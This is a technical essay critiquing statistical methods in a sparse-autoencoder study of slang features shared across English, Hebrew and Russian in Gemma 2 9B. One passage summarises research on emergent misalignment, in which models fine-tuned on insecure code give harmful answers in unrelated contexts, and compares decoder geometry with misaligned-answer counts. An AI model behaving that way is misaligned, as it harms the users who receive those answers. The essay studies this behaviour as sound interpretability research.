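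Dense features would dominate any comparison based only on which features fire. For instance, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) computes the Jaccard index between the sets of features that fire on the last token of each of two texts. A dense feature can easily be in both sets whatever the texts are about, so these scores are best interpreted by comparing them across pairs of texts.

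A feature that fires on every token has a Δ of exactly zero, so Δ excludes it. The more worrying features fire on perhaps half of all tokens and track something that differs between slang and literal uses. For example, "fire" is a noun in its literal sense but works more like an adjective in "that movie was straight fire". If slang uses differ in part of speech or sentence position in all three languages, a dense feature for either could appear on every list even if it is unrelated to informality. Label shuffling would not detect this, because the feature really is associated with the labels.

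The published figures suggest that dense features don't make up most of the layer-20 core. Seven of its ten features also appear in at least one language's top ten, and none of the seven fires on more than 8.4% of literal tokens in those lists. By contrast, the Hebrew top ten includes a feature outside the core that fires on 71.1% of slang tokens and 56.6% of literal ones.

Kialy and colleagues count each token of a target word as a separate observation. English has 977 slang tokens from 968 instances, but Hebrew and Russian have nearly 1.9 tokens per slang instance. Tokens from the same word share a sentence and a label, so they are not independent. Shuffling their labels separately overstates the sample size and makes the null distribution too narrow. If a feature always fired on all of a word's tokens or none of them, the true standard deviation of Δ in Hebrew and Russian would be about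 1.4 times what this shuffle gives. Shuffling labels between whole instances fixes this by keeping each word's tokens under one label.

**Few distinct words.** A more serious problem is that the study pools all the words of a language before computing Δ. Using the same words on both sides rules out word detectors only if every word has the same proportion of slang uses. Suppose one word has 80 slang and 20 literal uses, while all the other words together have 120 and 280. A feature that fires on every use of the first word, in either sense, has

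Δ = 80/200 − 20/300 ≈ 0.33

This would put it near the top of any of the study's lists, although it doesn't separate slang from literal use. Such a feature could also recur across languages. The word for "fire" is a target word in all three, and "bomb" is among the five most common slang words in both Hebrew and Russian, so a feature for fire or explosions could reach several lists if these words are used as slang more often than the others.

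Shuffling labels only among uses of the same word would control for this. Each word would keep its number of slang uses, so the feature in the example would have a Δ of 0.33 in every shuffle, and the null overlap would include it. Kialy and colleagues describe shuffling within each language but don't mention grouping by word or sentence.

A within-word shuffle doesn't show that a result would hold for new words. To test that, one can compute Δ separately for each word and average the results. To build the null, one randomly decides for each word whether to reverse the sign of its differences, and applies that decision to every feature. Fifteen Russian words allow 32,768 combinations of signs, which is enough for this test. But an average over words gives a rare word as much influence as a common one, so words with very few uses would need to be left out or given less weight.

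How much this matters varies by language. Feature 35440 fires on 59.9% of English slang tokens, and the most common English word accounts for only 5.7% of slang instances, so the feature must respond to many different words. In Hebrew it fires on 24.0% of slang tokens, but a single word accounts for 26.6% of slang instances and could explain nearly all of that firing. Since a core feature has to be on all three lists, the evidence that it is shared can be no stronger than the evidence from Hebrew.

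### Ranking by effect on the output

A feature can fire more on slang in every language but matter to the output in only one. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they gave language models spatial reasoning problems in English, Chinese and Arabic, such as finding the relative position of two objects or the end point of a series of moves. The languages shared some SAE features when ranked by how often they fired, but the overlap was substantially lower when features were ranked by attribution, measured as activation times gradient. They conclude that the model reaches similar results through different internal pathways in different languages.

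That conclusion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. An and colleagues report an overlap of 12% to 18% between different kinds of spatial task, but they give no figures for the overlap between languages under either ranking and report no null comparison. Dense features would also make lists ranked by firing frequency overlap to some extent, as frequent features did in the shuffled slang lists, so some drop was likely in any case.

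An and colleagues also trained their SAEs on little data, about 300,000 to 420,000 tokens "depending on language". For Qwen2.5-7B, whose SAEs have 114,688 features, that is fewer than four tokens per feature. The description also suggests that each language had its own SAE. If so, feature 500 in English and feature 500 in Chinese would be unrelated, and the comparison would need a matching step that the study doesn't describe.

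Attribution could also be a noisier score, and noise alone reduces overlap. One way to check is to split one language's data in half, rank the features on each half and count how many the two lists share. If two halves of the English data share only 30 of their top 100 features by attribution, then 20 shared between English and Chinese is a lot. The same check would help interpret the slang study, because whether 10 out of 100 is few depends on how many features two halves of the Russian data would share.

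Features selected by their effects can still overlap across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) selected features by their influence on concepts such as past tense and masculine gender. For most concepts, several features were influential in nearly all the languages. Grammatical categories may be more uniform across languages than spatial reasoning is, but this explanation has less support than the finding that features ranked by causal effect can be shared. For slang, ranking by attribution would show whether the ten recurring features found by ranking on frequency are also among those that most affect the output in each language.

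### What a significant overlap licenses

If the overlap exceeds a null that accounts for words and instances, researchers can conclude that some features of this SAE are associated with the labelled contrast in every language tested. That conclusion is probably true for the slang study, though it is least certain for Hebrew. It applies to the ten core features as a group. Shuffled labels produce 0.74 shared features on average, so one of the ten could easily be there by chance, most likely one of the weakest.

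The other 210 features at layer 20 are not necessarily language-specific, because a feature ranked 101st in Russian counts as absent from Russian even if its Δ is almost the same as that of the feature ranked 100th. Some absences are clear. Feature 115163, for example, has a Δ of 22.1 points in Hebrew, 37.9 in Russian and zero in English. Judging the rest would require each feature's score in each language and the uncertainty of that score.

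A significant overlap does give researchers a reason to examine these ten features together, starting with their decoder vectors.

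## Measuring how close the shared decoder vectors are

The ten core features at layer 20 have 45 pairs of decoder vectors, and the usual summary of how close they are is the mean pairwise cosine. Any set of vectors has one, so the number needs a reference. Kialy and colleagues supply one with their *island score*, which divides the mean pairwise cosine inside the core by the mean absolute cosine between core features and randomly sampled features:

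| | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the core | 9 | 10 |
| Pairs | 36 | 45 |
| Mean pairwise cosine in the core | 0.065 | 0.152 |
| Mean absolute cosine, core to random features | 0.0150 | 0.0195 |
| Island score | 4.3 | 7.8 |

They conclude that the core occupies a denser region of decoder space than random features do, especially at layer 20.

### Cosines between random directions

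The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the first axis of the space lies along one unit vector, its cosine with another unit vector is that vector's first entry. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special in a random direction, so the average square is 1/d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution as d grows, which makes the mean absolute cosine about √(2/(πd)). For Gemma 2 9B, with d = 3,584, the standard deviation is 0.0167 and the mean absolute cosine is 0.0133.

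The cosines of different random pairs are uncorrelated, even when two pairs share a vector, so the mean over 45 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0167/√45, or about 0.0025. The core's mean cosine of 0.152 is about 61 of these standard deviations above zero. At layer 9, with 36 pairs, the corresponding figure is about 23.

This is essentially the *Rayleigh test*, a classical test of whether directions are spread evenly. In *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015) write its high-dimensional form as a rescaled sum of pairwise cosines.

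If all 131,072 decoder vectors at layer 20 pointed in random directions, the closest of their 8.6 billion pairs would have a cosine of about 0.11, according to a formula from Cai and colleagues for the smallest angle among many random directions. The average pair in the core has a higher cosine than that.

So chance alignment of random directions can't explain the result. But this is a weak test, because the decoder vectors of a trained SAE are not random directions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features that respond to a single word with the other features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The other features had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.022. For ten random directions in that space, the mean pairwise cosine would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.0054, so ten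 ordinary features would typically have a mean four standard deviations above chance.

The slang study's figures contain a milder sign of the same thing. The mean absolute cosine between core and random features at layer 20 is 0.0195, which is what random directions would give in about 1,700 dimensions rather than 3,584. In 1,700 dimensions, the mean over 45 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0036, so a mean of 0.152 would still be far outside the range expected by chance. A stricter test would use reference features that resemble the core features in everything except their link with slang.

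### How the island score behaves

Unrelated features would score about 0, because positive and negative cosines cancel in the numerator, which is a signed average, but not in the denominator, which averages absolute values. Kialy and colleagues treat a score well above 1 as the sign of a coherent cluster, which wrongly suggests that unrelated features would score about 1. For ten random directions, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even a score of 1 would be more than five standard deviations above chance.

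The mismatch doesn't favour the study's claim. If both averages used absolute values, unrelated features would score about 1, and the core would still score at least 7.8, since the mean of absolute values is never smaller than the signed mean. Using signed averages for both would make the ratio unstable, because the denominator would be close to zero. In an earlier version of the slang study, the mean pairwise cosine among random features was about 0.001. Dividing 0.152 by that gives 152, and another draw of random features might give a large negative number.

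The score is also hard to compare across models, because cosines between random directions shrink as the number of dimensions grows. A mean pairwise cosine of 0.152 is 11.4 times the average for random directions in 3,584 dimensions, but only 5.3 times the average in GPT-2 Small's 768. Cho and colleagues report a ratio of 4.7, but they divide one signed average by another (0.103 for single-word features by 0.022 for the rest), so it isn't on the same scale as the slang study's 7.8. Reporting the two averages separately is simpler.

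Kialy and colleagues also report that the score is stable over five random draws. These draws change only the reference features, and so only the denominator. The ten core features are the same in every draw, so the draws don't test how the score depends on them. That dependence is the larger uncertainty, since chance and the choice of cut-off both affect which features are in the core.

The earlier version of the study listed a layer-20 core of nine features, only one of which (35440) is among the current ten, and gave a mean pairwise cosine of 0.126. The list conflicts with other tables in the same version. Feature 3249 supposedly had the highest average Δ, at 42.6 points, but it was missing from the top ten of every language. The 0.126 may not have been calculated from those nine features. If it was, a largely mistaken core was nearly as close together as the corrected one, and this level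 of closeness would be weak evidence that the features have anything to do with slang. Anyone could easily check this because the decoder vectors are public.

### What an average over 45 pairs can hide

Very different arrangements of ten vectors can have the same mean pairwise cosine, and some tightly aligned arrangements have a low one:

| Arrangement of ten vectors | Cosines of the 45 pairs | Mean | Mean absolute |
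|---|---|---|---|
| All equally close | 45 at 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Five close together, five unrelated to anything | 10 at 0.684, 35 at 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Two separate groups of five | 20 at 0.342, 25 at 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| On one line, seven one way and three the other | 24 at 1, 21 at −1 | 0.067 | 1 |
| On one line, five each way | 20 at 1, 25 at −1 | −0.111 | 1 |

Only the first of the three arrangements with a mean of 0.152 fits the idea that the whole core belongs together. In the second, half the core is unrelated to the other half. The layer-9 result could come from even fewer features. Three vectors with cosines of 0.78 to one another would produce the average of 0.065 even if the other six were orthogonal to them and to each other.

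Recomputing the mean with each feature left out in turn would help tell these cases apart. If all pairs are equally close, the mean stays at 0.152 whichever feature is left out. If five features are close and five are unrelated, leaving out a close feature lowers the mean to 0.114, and leaving out an unrelated one raises it to 0.190. Printing all 45 cosines would be simpler still, but the slang study does not do this.

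The last two rows show how opposed vectors cancel in a signed mean. With five vectors pointing each way, the mean is as low as it can be for ten vectors, even though all ten lie on one line. Sun and colleagues found opposed vectors in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, where many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors and nearly opposite encoder rows. They paired each feature with every other feature, multiplied the encoder cosine by the decoder cosine for each pair, and took the highest product as the feature's score. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens.

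*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains these pairs with an SAE that encodes a single number. Firing strengths can't be negative, so one feature covers only one side of zero. The best SAE has one feature if the number is usually zero, and two features with opposite decoder vectors if it varies on most inputs. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative firing strengths.

I expect less cancellation in the slang core, because Δ selects only features that fire more on slang. If a feature fires more on slang, a feature whose decoder vector points the opposite way usually fires more on literal use and has a negative Δ. Opposed features could still both enter the core if, for example, slang is more extreme than literal language in both praise and contempt.

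*Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (2025) notes that the Rayleigh test cannot detect vectors spread equally in both directions along an axis, however strong the pattern. The Bingham test, which uses squared cosines, can detect them. Reporting the mean absolute or mean squared cosine alongside the signed mean would reveal patterns that the signed mean can hide.

### How close is 0.152?

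A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, and the layer-9 value of 0.065 to about 86. About two-thirds of random pairs in this space lie within one degree of a right angle, so a nine-degree difference from 90 is large by comparison. But 81 degrees is much wider than what most people would mean by "pointing in similar directions".

Small cosines can add up over ten vectors, though. If all 45 cosines are equal, each vector behaves like the sum of a common direction with weight √0.152, or about 0.39, and a remainder orthogonal to the other nine vectors. The common direction accounts for about 15% of each vector's squared length. Averaging the ten vectors preserves the common part and shrinks the remainders, so the average has a cosine of about 0.80 with the common direction. The same calculation for layer 9 gives about 0.62.

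This gives some support to a remark by Kialy and colleagues that greater closeness makes the averaged steering vector represent the concept more faithfully. But the calculation assumes that the cosines are equal. Even if they aren't, the average has a mean cosine of 0.49 with the ten vectors, up from 0.32 if the vectors were all at right angles. But if five are close and five unrelated, the average has a cosine of 0.77 with each of the close five and only 0.21 with each of the others, so the steering vector would represent half of the core poorly.

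A mean pairwise cosine of this size also may not come from a shared concept. The single-word features that Cho and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small have a mean of 0.103, although they respond to many different words. Being the same kind of feature seems to be enough to bring their decoder vectors somewhat closer together.

### Why a plot cannot settle the question

Papers often accompany such numbers with a two-dimensional plot in which the features of interest form a tight group. The slang study's plot shows the core in colour and random features in grey, and the core looks tighter at layer 20 than at layer 9. Kialy and colleagues rightly say that the plot is only an illustration and that the quantitative evidence comes from cosines in the full space.

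A plot that preserved the distances between vectors would show very little clustering. The distance between two unit vectors is √(2 − 2·cosine), so two vectors with a cosine of 0.152 are 1.30 apart, 8% closer than two vectors at a right angle, which are 1.41 apart. A two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances among hundreds of vectors in 3,584 dimensions, so whether an island appears depends heavily on which distances the plotting method distorts.

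With a linear projection, the choice of axis alone can make some vectors look like a separate group. If we average ten random directions and project those ten and a large set of other random directions onto that average, the ten will be at about 0.32 and the rest will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.017. The ten will appear about 19 standard deviations from the others, although they have nothing in common except that they determined the axis.

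Nonlinear methods can mislead too. t-SNE, one of the most popular, is designed to keep near neighbours together in the plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that we cannot always infer from the plot how strongly the data cluster. In one of its examples, points at nearly equal distances from one another appear as two clear clusters. In another, data that divide easily into two clusters, except for one badly placed point, appear as a shapeless blob. A visible cluster may therefore not be real, although earlier theory showed that t-SNE preserves well-separated clusters. The first example is more relevant here, because distances of 1.30 and 1.41 are also nearly equal. Kialy and colleagues don't name their projection method, so it is hard to judge how much it distorts the distances.

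### Which inner product?

All the cosines so far use the ordinary *inner product*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Other inner products give some directions more weight than others. With a symmetric matrix M that assigns every nonzero vector a positive length, the cosine becomes

cos_M(x, y) = xᵀMy / √(xᵀMx · yᵀMy)

The ordinary cosine is the case where M is the identity matrix.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an inner product does not follow from the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Researchers introduce one when they measure cosines. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves a subspace's dimension but can change the angles inside it. If such a change turns every activation x into Ax, the decoder vectors become Adᵢ, and one can adjust the encoder so that every feature fires exactly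 as before. The ranked lists and the shared core would then stay the same, but the mean pairwise cosine and the island score could change a lot.

The best-known alternative is the *causal inner product*, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation λ by an *unembedding vector* γ(y) for each possible next token y, and a larger product makes that token more likely. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that replacing γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ₀, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because every token's product shifts by the same amount. These replacements can change the angles between vectors, so the model's outputs can't be used to tell which angles are right.

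The causal inner product resolves this with an A that tends to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it is plural. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives A = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

For vectors that add to the final activation, this means using M = Σ. Suppose Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, but under M = Σ their cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. For unembedding vectors the correct matrix is the inverse of Σ, which would give the same two vectors a cosine of −0.6, so applying the unembedding formula to decoder vectors can get even the sign of the cosine wrong.

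The causal inner product applies to the model's final activation, but the slang study's SAEs read earlier layers. Suvorikova and colleagues give a version for such layers that uses M = JᵀJ, where the matrix J approximates how a small change at the SAE's layer changes the output. J may map some directions to zero, and the cosine is undefined for those. Orthogonal decoder vectors with identical effects on the output have a cosine of 1 under this measure, so it tests for similar effects more than for closeness in the ordinary sense.

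There is still a good case for using the ordinary inner product to describe an SAE. Training minimizes the ordinary squared error of the reconstruction, and Yao and colleagues show that among these changes of coordinates, only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve that error in general. They also consider a change to the attention layers that preserves the model's function but makes the angles between its internal "query" and "key" vectors arbitrary. The slang study's SAEs take as input the *residual stream*, the main activation vector passed from layer to layer, which this change doesn't affect.

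The value 0.152 is a valid measure of how close the core's decoder vectors are in this dictionary. To conclude that these directions are related in the model's computation, we would also want the core to stand out under an inner product tied to the model's output. The cosines with reference features would have to use the same inner product, since changing it can also bring unrelated features closer together.

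## Choosing what to compare the shared features with

The core features at layer 20 have more in common than recurring in three languages. They all fire on the target words, most of them do so fairly often, and they all respond to a difference between slang and literal use. Any of these could bring decoder vectors closer together. Kialy and colleagues compare the core only with features that they sampled at random from the whole dictionary, and such features mostly have none of these properties. A stricter comparison uses features that resemble the core in more respects:

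| Reference set | What it has in common with the core | What a closer core would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of vectors and of dimensions | Chance alignment |
| Random features of the same SAE | The dictionary | A shape that all the dictionary's vectors have |
| Features that fire equally often on the target words | Firing frequency and the words themselves | Closeness among all features active on these words |
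| Unshared features from the same top-100 lists | The link with slang | Closeness among slang features in general |
| Cores from the whole procedure under shuffled labels | Every step of the selection, but no link with slang | Closeness that the selection itself produces |

### Random directions and random features

The layer-20 core is far closer together than random directions would be, but the decoder vectors of a trained SAE are not spread evenly in the first place. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the decoder vectors vary along each of their main axes in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller version of the slang study's model. For random directions, the variance would be about the same along every axis. In these SAEs it fell off as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, so the hundredth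 axis has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12 and about a third at the other two layers. Cosines between decoder vectors in such an SAE vary more widely than cosines between random directions, so a high average cosine is less surprising.

If Gemma 2 9B behaves similarly, this might help explain why the features in the slang core are closer together at layer 20, near the middle of the model, than at layer 9. It probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the mean absolute cosine between core and random features is 30% higher at layer 20 than at layer 9, while the mean cosine within the core more than doubles.

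Comparing the shared features with random features from the same SAE controls for the dictionary's global geometry. In the slang study, the 1,000 random features have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20, and their signed mean cosine with the core is also practically zero. Kialy and colleagues conclude that the core's closeness is not an artefact of that geometry, which seems right.

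But this only shows that the core features are more alike than features about arbitrary subjects. Nearly all the reference features have little to do with the words in the dataset. At layer 20, 169 of the 131,072 features fire on at least 5% of the slang tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them, compared with about seven at layer 9. Ten features about cooking, or ten about tax law, might well pass the same test.

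### Features from the same kind of text lie close together

Li and colleagues provide direct evidence that features for the same kind of text tend to have similar decoder vectors. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, let a be the number of blocks in which both fire, b and c the numbers in which only one or only the other fires, and d the number in which neither does. The *phi coefficient* is

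φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

φ is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Unlike the Jaccard index, it corrects for how often each feature fires. Two features that fire independently, each in half the blocks, have a Jaccard index of 1/3 but a φ of 0.

Li and colleagues grouped the features by φ, without using the decoder vectors, and then again using only decoder cosines. They measured the agreement between the two groupings by *adjusted mutual information*, which corrects for chance agreement. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got by randomly permuting the cosine-based group labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its decoder vector. On features not used in training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random unit vectors in place of the decoder vectors.

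These figures clearly show that the relationship exists, but they don't measure its strength, because with 16,000 features even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance.

The content of the groups matters more for the slang study. When Li and colleagues divided features into three groups, one covered code and mathematics, one covered mainly scientific papers, and one covered short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings. Features for informal language would presumably fall mostly in the dialogue group. They could then be closer to one another than to random features just because they all occur in conversation, so a fairer comparison would draw the random features from that group alone.

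This finding is compatible with the evidence from Costa and Tolooshams that training tends to push apart features that fire on the same token. A block has 256 tokens, so two features can fire in all the same blocks without ever firing on the same token.

### Matching on firing frequency

A better reference would be features that fire about as often on the target words as the core features do. This would mean replacing each core feature with a randomly chosen one that has a similar firing rate, then computing the mean pairwise cosine of the ten substitutes. Repeating this many times would show what values are normal for features active on these words.

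Frequency matters partly because it is related to geometry. Li and colleagues sorted the features of one Gemma Scope SAE by firing frequency and found that the decoder vectors in the last third lay more along the leading axes of the model's activations. Another example is that many dense features form opposed pairs.

Kialy and colleagues preserve firing frequency when they shuffle labels, but they use the shuffles only to test the number of shared features. At layer 20, the 169 features above the 5% threshold would give a small but usable pool for testing the cosines too. If the core features were closer together than the matched sets, we could conclude that being active on these words is not enough to explain why they are close. But the matched features may not separate slang from literal use, so the core features might still be close simply because they separate the two uses.

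### Slang features that are not shared

The study selected every feature on the layer-20 lists for the same contrast on the same words, so the features are probably related in meaning whether or not they recur across languages. Most features outside the core are on only one list. Of the 30 on exactly two lists, 14 are on the Hebrew and Russian lists, 11 on the English and Russian, and 5 on the English and Hebrew.

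The most direct test of whether the *shared* features form a coherent group is to compare them with sets of ten unshared slang features, but the slang study does not report this comparison. If the unshared sets also had a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.15, slang features would be close together in general, whether or not they were shared across languages. If the unshared sets had a mean of 0.03 instead, closeness would be associated with being shared.

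Some of the study's other results suggest the difference could be small. Kialy and colleagues multiplied decoder vectors by the model's unembedding matrix to find the tokens each feature promotes most. The two strongest core features promote words like "dudes", "vibes" and "dope". Feature 115163, which is outside the core because its Δ in English is zero, promotes "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna". Feature 3598, which is only on the Russian list, promotes "amazing" and "fantastic".

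Kialy and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards English in the unembedding matrix. That bias would explain why the words are English, but not why they include "gonna". Only about half of the core features promote recognisably informal words, so by this rough measure some unshared features look more like slang features than some core features do.

The comparison should match features on Δ as well. A core feature has to score well in three languages, while a feature can get into the lower half of one list partly by luck. The unshared features therefore probably include more that are unrelated to slang, which would lower their mean cosine and make the core look more coherent by comparison. The study's published top-ten lists for layer 20 contain 16 features outside the core, which give 120 pairs of strong features to start with.

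Features from one language, particularly Hebrew, may also be close because they respond to the same few words, so it would help to report cosines within and between languages separately. If the cosines between core and unshared features are as high as those within the core, the core is just part of a larger cluster of slang features.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that when a concept varies along several dimensions, an SAE tends to split it into many features with nearly the same direction. Suppose the concept spans d dimensions, at most k features may fire for it at once, and k is smaller than d. If the concept's activations have length t and the reconstruction may be off by at most ε, the number of features needed is at least

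C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. Take a concept whose activations lie on a quarter of a circle. If only one feature may fire at a time and the error may not exceed 10% of the activation's length, the SAE needs eight features, spaced about 11 degrees apart. Their mean pairwise cosine is 0.79. If two features may fire together, two are enough, and they can be at a right angle.

The paper illustrates splitting with the months of the year in Mistral 7B. Twelve SAE features dominated the representation of months but accounted for only 28% of the total activation of the 77 features selected for responding to month names. The paper's other argument, that training favours more directions than a concept needs, may not apply to the slang study because the argument assumes a penalty on total firing strength, which Gemma Scope does not use.

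If informality is a concept of this kind, its pieces could be close together whether they fire in one language or in three. The core would then contain whichever pieces happened to be useful in all three. But near-duplicates should have cosines far above the core's average of 0.152. Splitting could explain that average only if a few very close pairs accounted for most of it, which could be checked by looking at the 45 individual cosines.

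### Two studies with closer comparisons

Cho and colleagues got their ratio of 4.7 by comparing single-token features with other active features in the same layer, which is stricter than sampling from a whole dictionary at random. A feature counted as single-token if its strongest activation was well above the next and at least 60% of its top 20 activating tokens were forms of the same complete word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, 91% of them in the first layer.

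The ratio depended heavily on how the researchers separated the two groups. With the same SAE, it ranged from 2.1 to 5.2 as they varied the thresholds, and reached 7.5 when they used a purer comparison set and looked at the top 10 tokens instead of the top 20. The slang study's island score of 7.8 is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how it changes with the reference set.

The single-token features almost never fire together (their Jaccard index is below 0.001), so co-occurrence on the same token cannot explain why they are close. They may be close because they resemble the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Their decoder vectors have a mean cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of the word they respond to, compared with 0.39 for the other features. If the rest of each decoder vector were unrelated to the others, a mean cosine of 0.23 among the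 embeddings would produce the observed mean of 0.103 among the features. Features for unrelated words could therefore be close because they inherit something common to all embeddings.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, come nearer to the comparison that the slang study needs. They investigated *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on narrow material, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully in other contexts too. Their explanation is that training on insecure code pushes activations along the direction of an insecure-code feature, d. If the push has size α, it changes the firing strength of another feature j by about

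α(dⱼ · d)

so features for toxic language would also grow stronger if their directions were close to d. This assumes that each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same.

To test the idea, they selected the 100 features most associated with insecure code, the 100 most associated with secure code, and the 100 most associated with toxic text. They then took the highest cosines between each set of code features and the toxic features, and averaged them:

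| Model | Insecure code and toxic text | Secure code and toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 |

Bad advice on health, careers and law gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B, averaging 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for good advice.

Comparing the insecure-code features with secure-code features is a strong design because both come from the same kind of data and selection procedure. Comparing them with random features would not have shown whether all code features are close to toxic ones. The secure-code features rule that out, and are hardly closer to toxic features than random directions would be. The highest of 100 cosines between random directions averages about 0.052 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, and about 0.042 in the 3,584 dimensions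 of Gemma 2 9B.

Features that are on both the insecure-code list and the toxic list raise the average, because each has a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the toxic list and the other 83 were no closer than chance, the average would be about 0.21, as it is in Gemma 2 2B. That result would reflect the overlap between the lists, not closeness between *different* features. To tell these cases apart, one would have to remove the features that are on both lists before computing the cosines.

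The link with behaviour is also mixed. Among the three Gemma models, those with higher similarity gave more misaligned answers after training on insecure code (97, 63 and 6, from the smallest model to the largest). But Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity and gave only 35, while gpt-oss 20B gave 81. Gemma 2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after training on *secure* code, though its secure-code features are no closer to toxic features than expected by chance. Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational.

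The geometry did have a practical use. Removing the half of a mixed training set that was closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and filtering with a language model as judge left 59.

### Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels

None of the sampled reference sets goes through the same selection as the core. To test whether this selection alone produces features with similar decoder vectors, one can repeat the label shuffles from the overlap test and compute the mean pairwise cosine of the features that recur in each shuffle. The resulting null distribution includes the effects of the scoring rule, the cut-off and the requirement that a feature recur.

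The shuffled lists share only 0.74 features on average, and forming a pair takes at least two. If the counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, only about 17% of shuffles would produce that many. Lengthening the three lists in each shuffle until they share ten features would solve this. With the real labels, this rule gives the same ten features as the slang study's core, apart from any ties.

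This test is the strictest about selection, but it can't replace the comparison with unshared slang features. The shuffled cores have no link with slang, so the features in the real core might be closer together than those in any shuffled core just because slang features tend to be close. It would also help to label the same sentences by another real property, such as positive or negative mood, and repeat the whole procedure. If the features shared for mood were as close together as those shared for slang, a mean cosine of 0.152 would be unremarkable for any real contrast.

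### Random decoders as a control

A more radical control is to choose the decoder vectors at random before training the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used this control to find out whether the usual tests of SAEs can detect meaningless features. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values (a *frozen decoder*). In another, each vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (a *soft-frozen decoder*). A third version fixed the encoder's directions instead (a *frozen encoder*).

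The abstract reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, without naming the baseline. The detailed results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B show which baseline came closest on each test:

| Test | Best baseline | Baseline score | Fully trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.72 |
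| Changing one fact while preserving others | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of activation variance explained | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.85 |

For the interpretability score, a language model described each of 200 features, and another instance of the model used each description to predict which passages would activate the feature. Sensible descriptions of the slang core are weak evidence that its directions are meaningful, because features with nearly random directions can get equally good descriptions.

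In 30 comparisons across models, layers and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for predicting concepts and in 20 for changing facts. Training the decoder does help, but much of the improvement shows up only weakly in these tests.

For the slang study, one could train an SAE on the same layer-20 activations with its decoder frozen at random values, then run the whole procedure on it. The encoder would still learn when each feature should fire, so some features could well recur across the three languages. But their decoder vectors could be close only by chance or because of the ranking, which might select features whose random vectors happen to point towards a direction that separates slang from literal use.

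This selection effect would be tiny with evenly spread random vectors. The ten vectors out of 131,072 that best matched the slang direction would have a cosine of about 0.067 with it, and so about 0.004 with one another. Korznikov and colleagues also tried random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations, which raised the share of variance that the frozen decoder explained from 0.43 to 0.57. Selection could matter much more with these vectors. If the slang direction accounted for about 1.1% of the variance in the activations, the ten best-matched vectors would have a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.15, even though the decoder had learned nothing. The covariance-matched vectors are therefore the better control.

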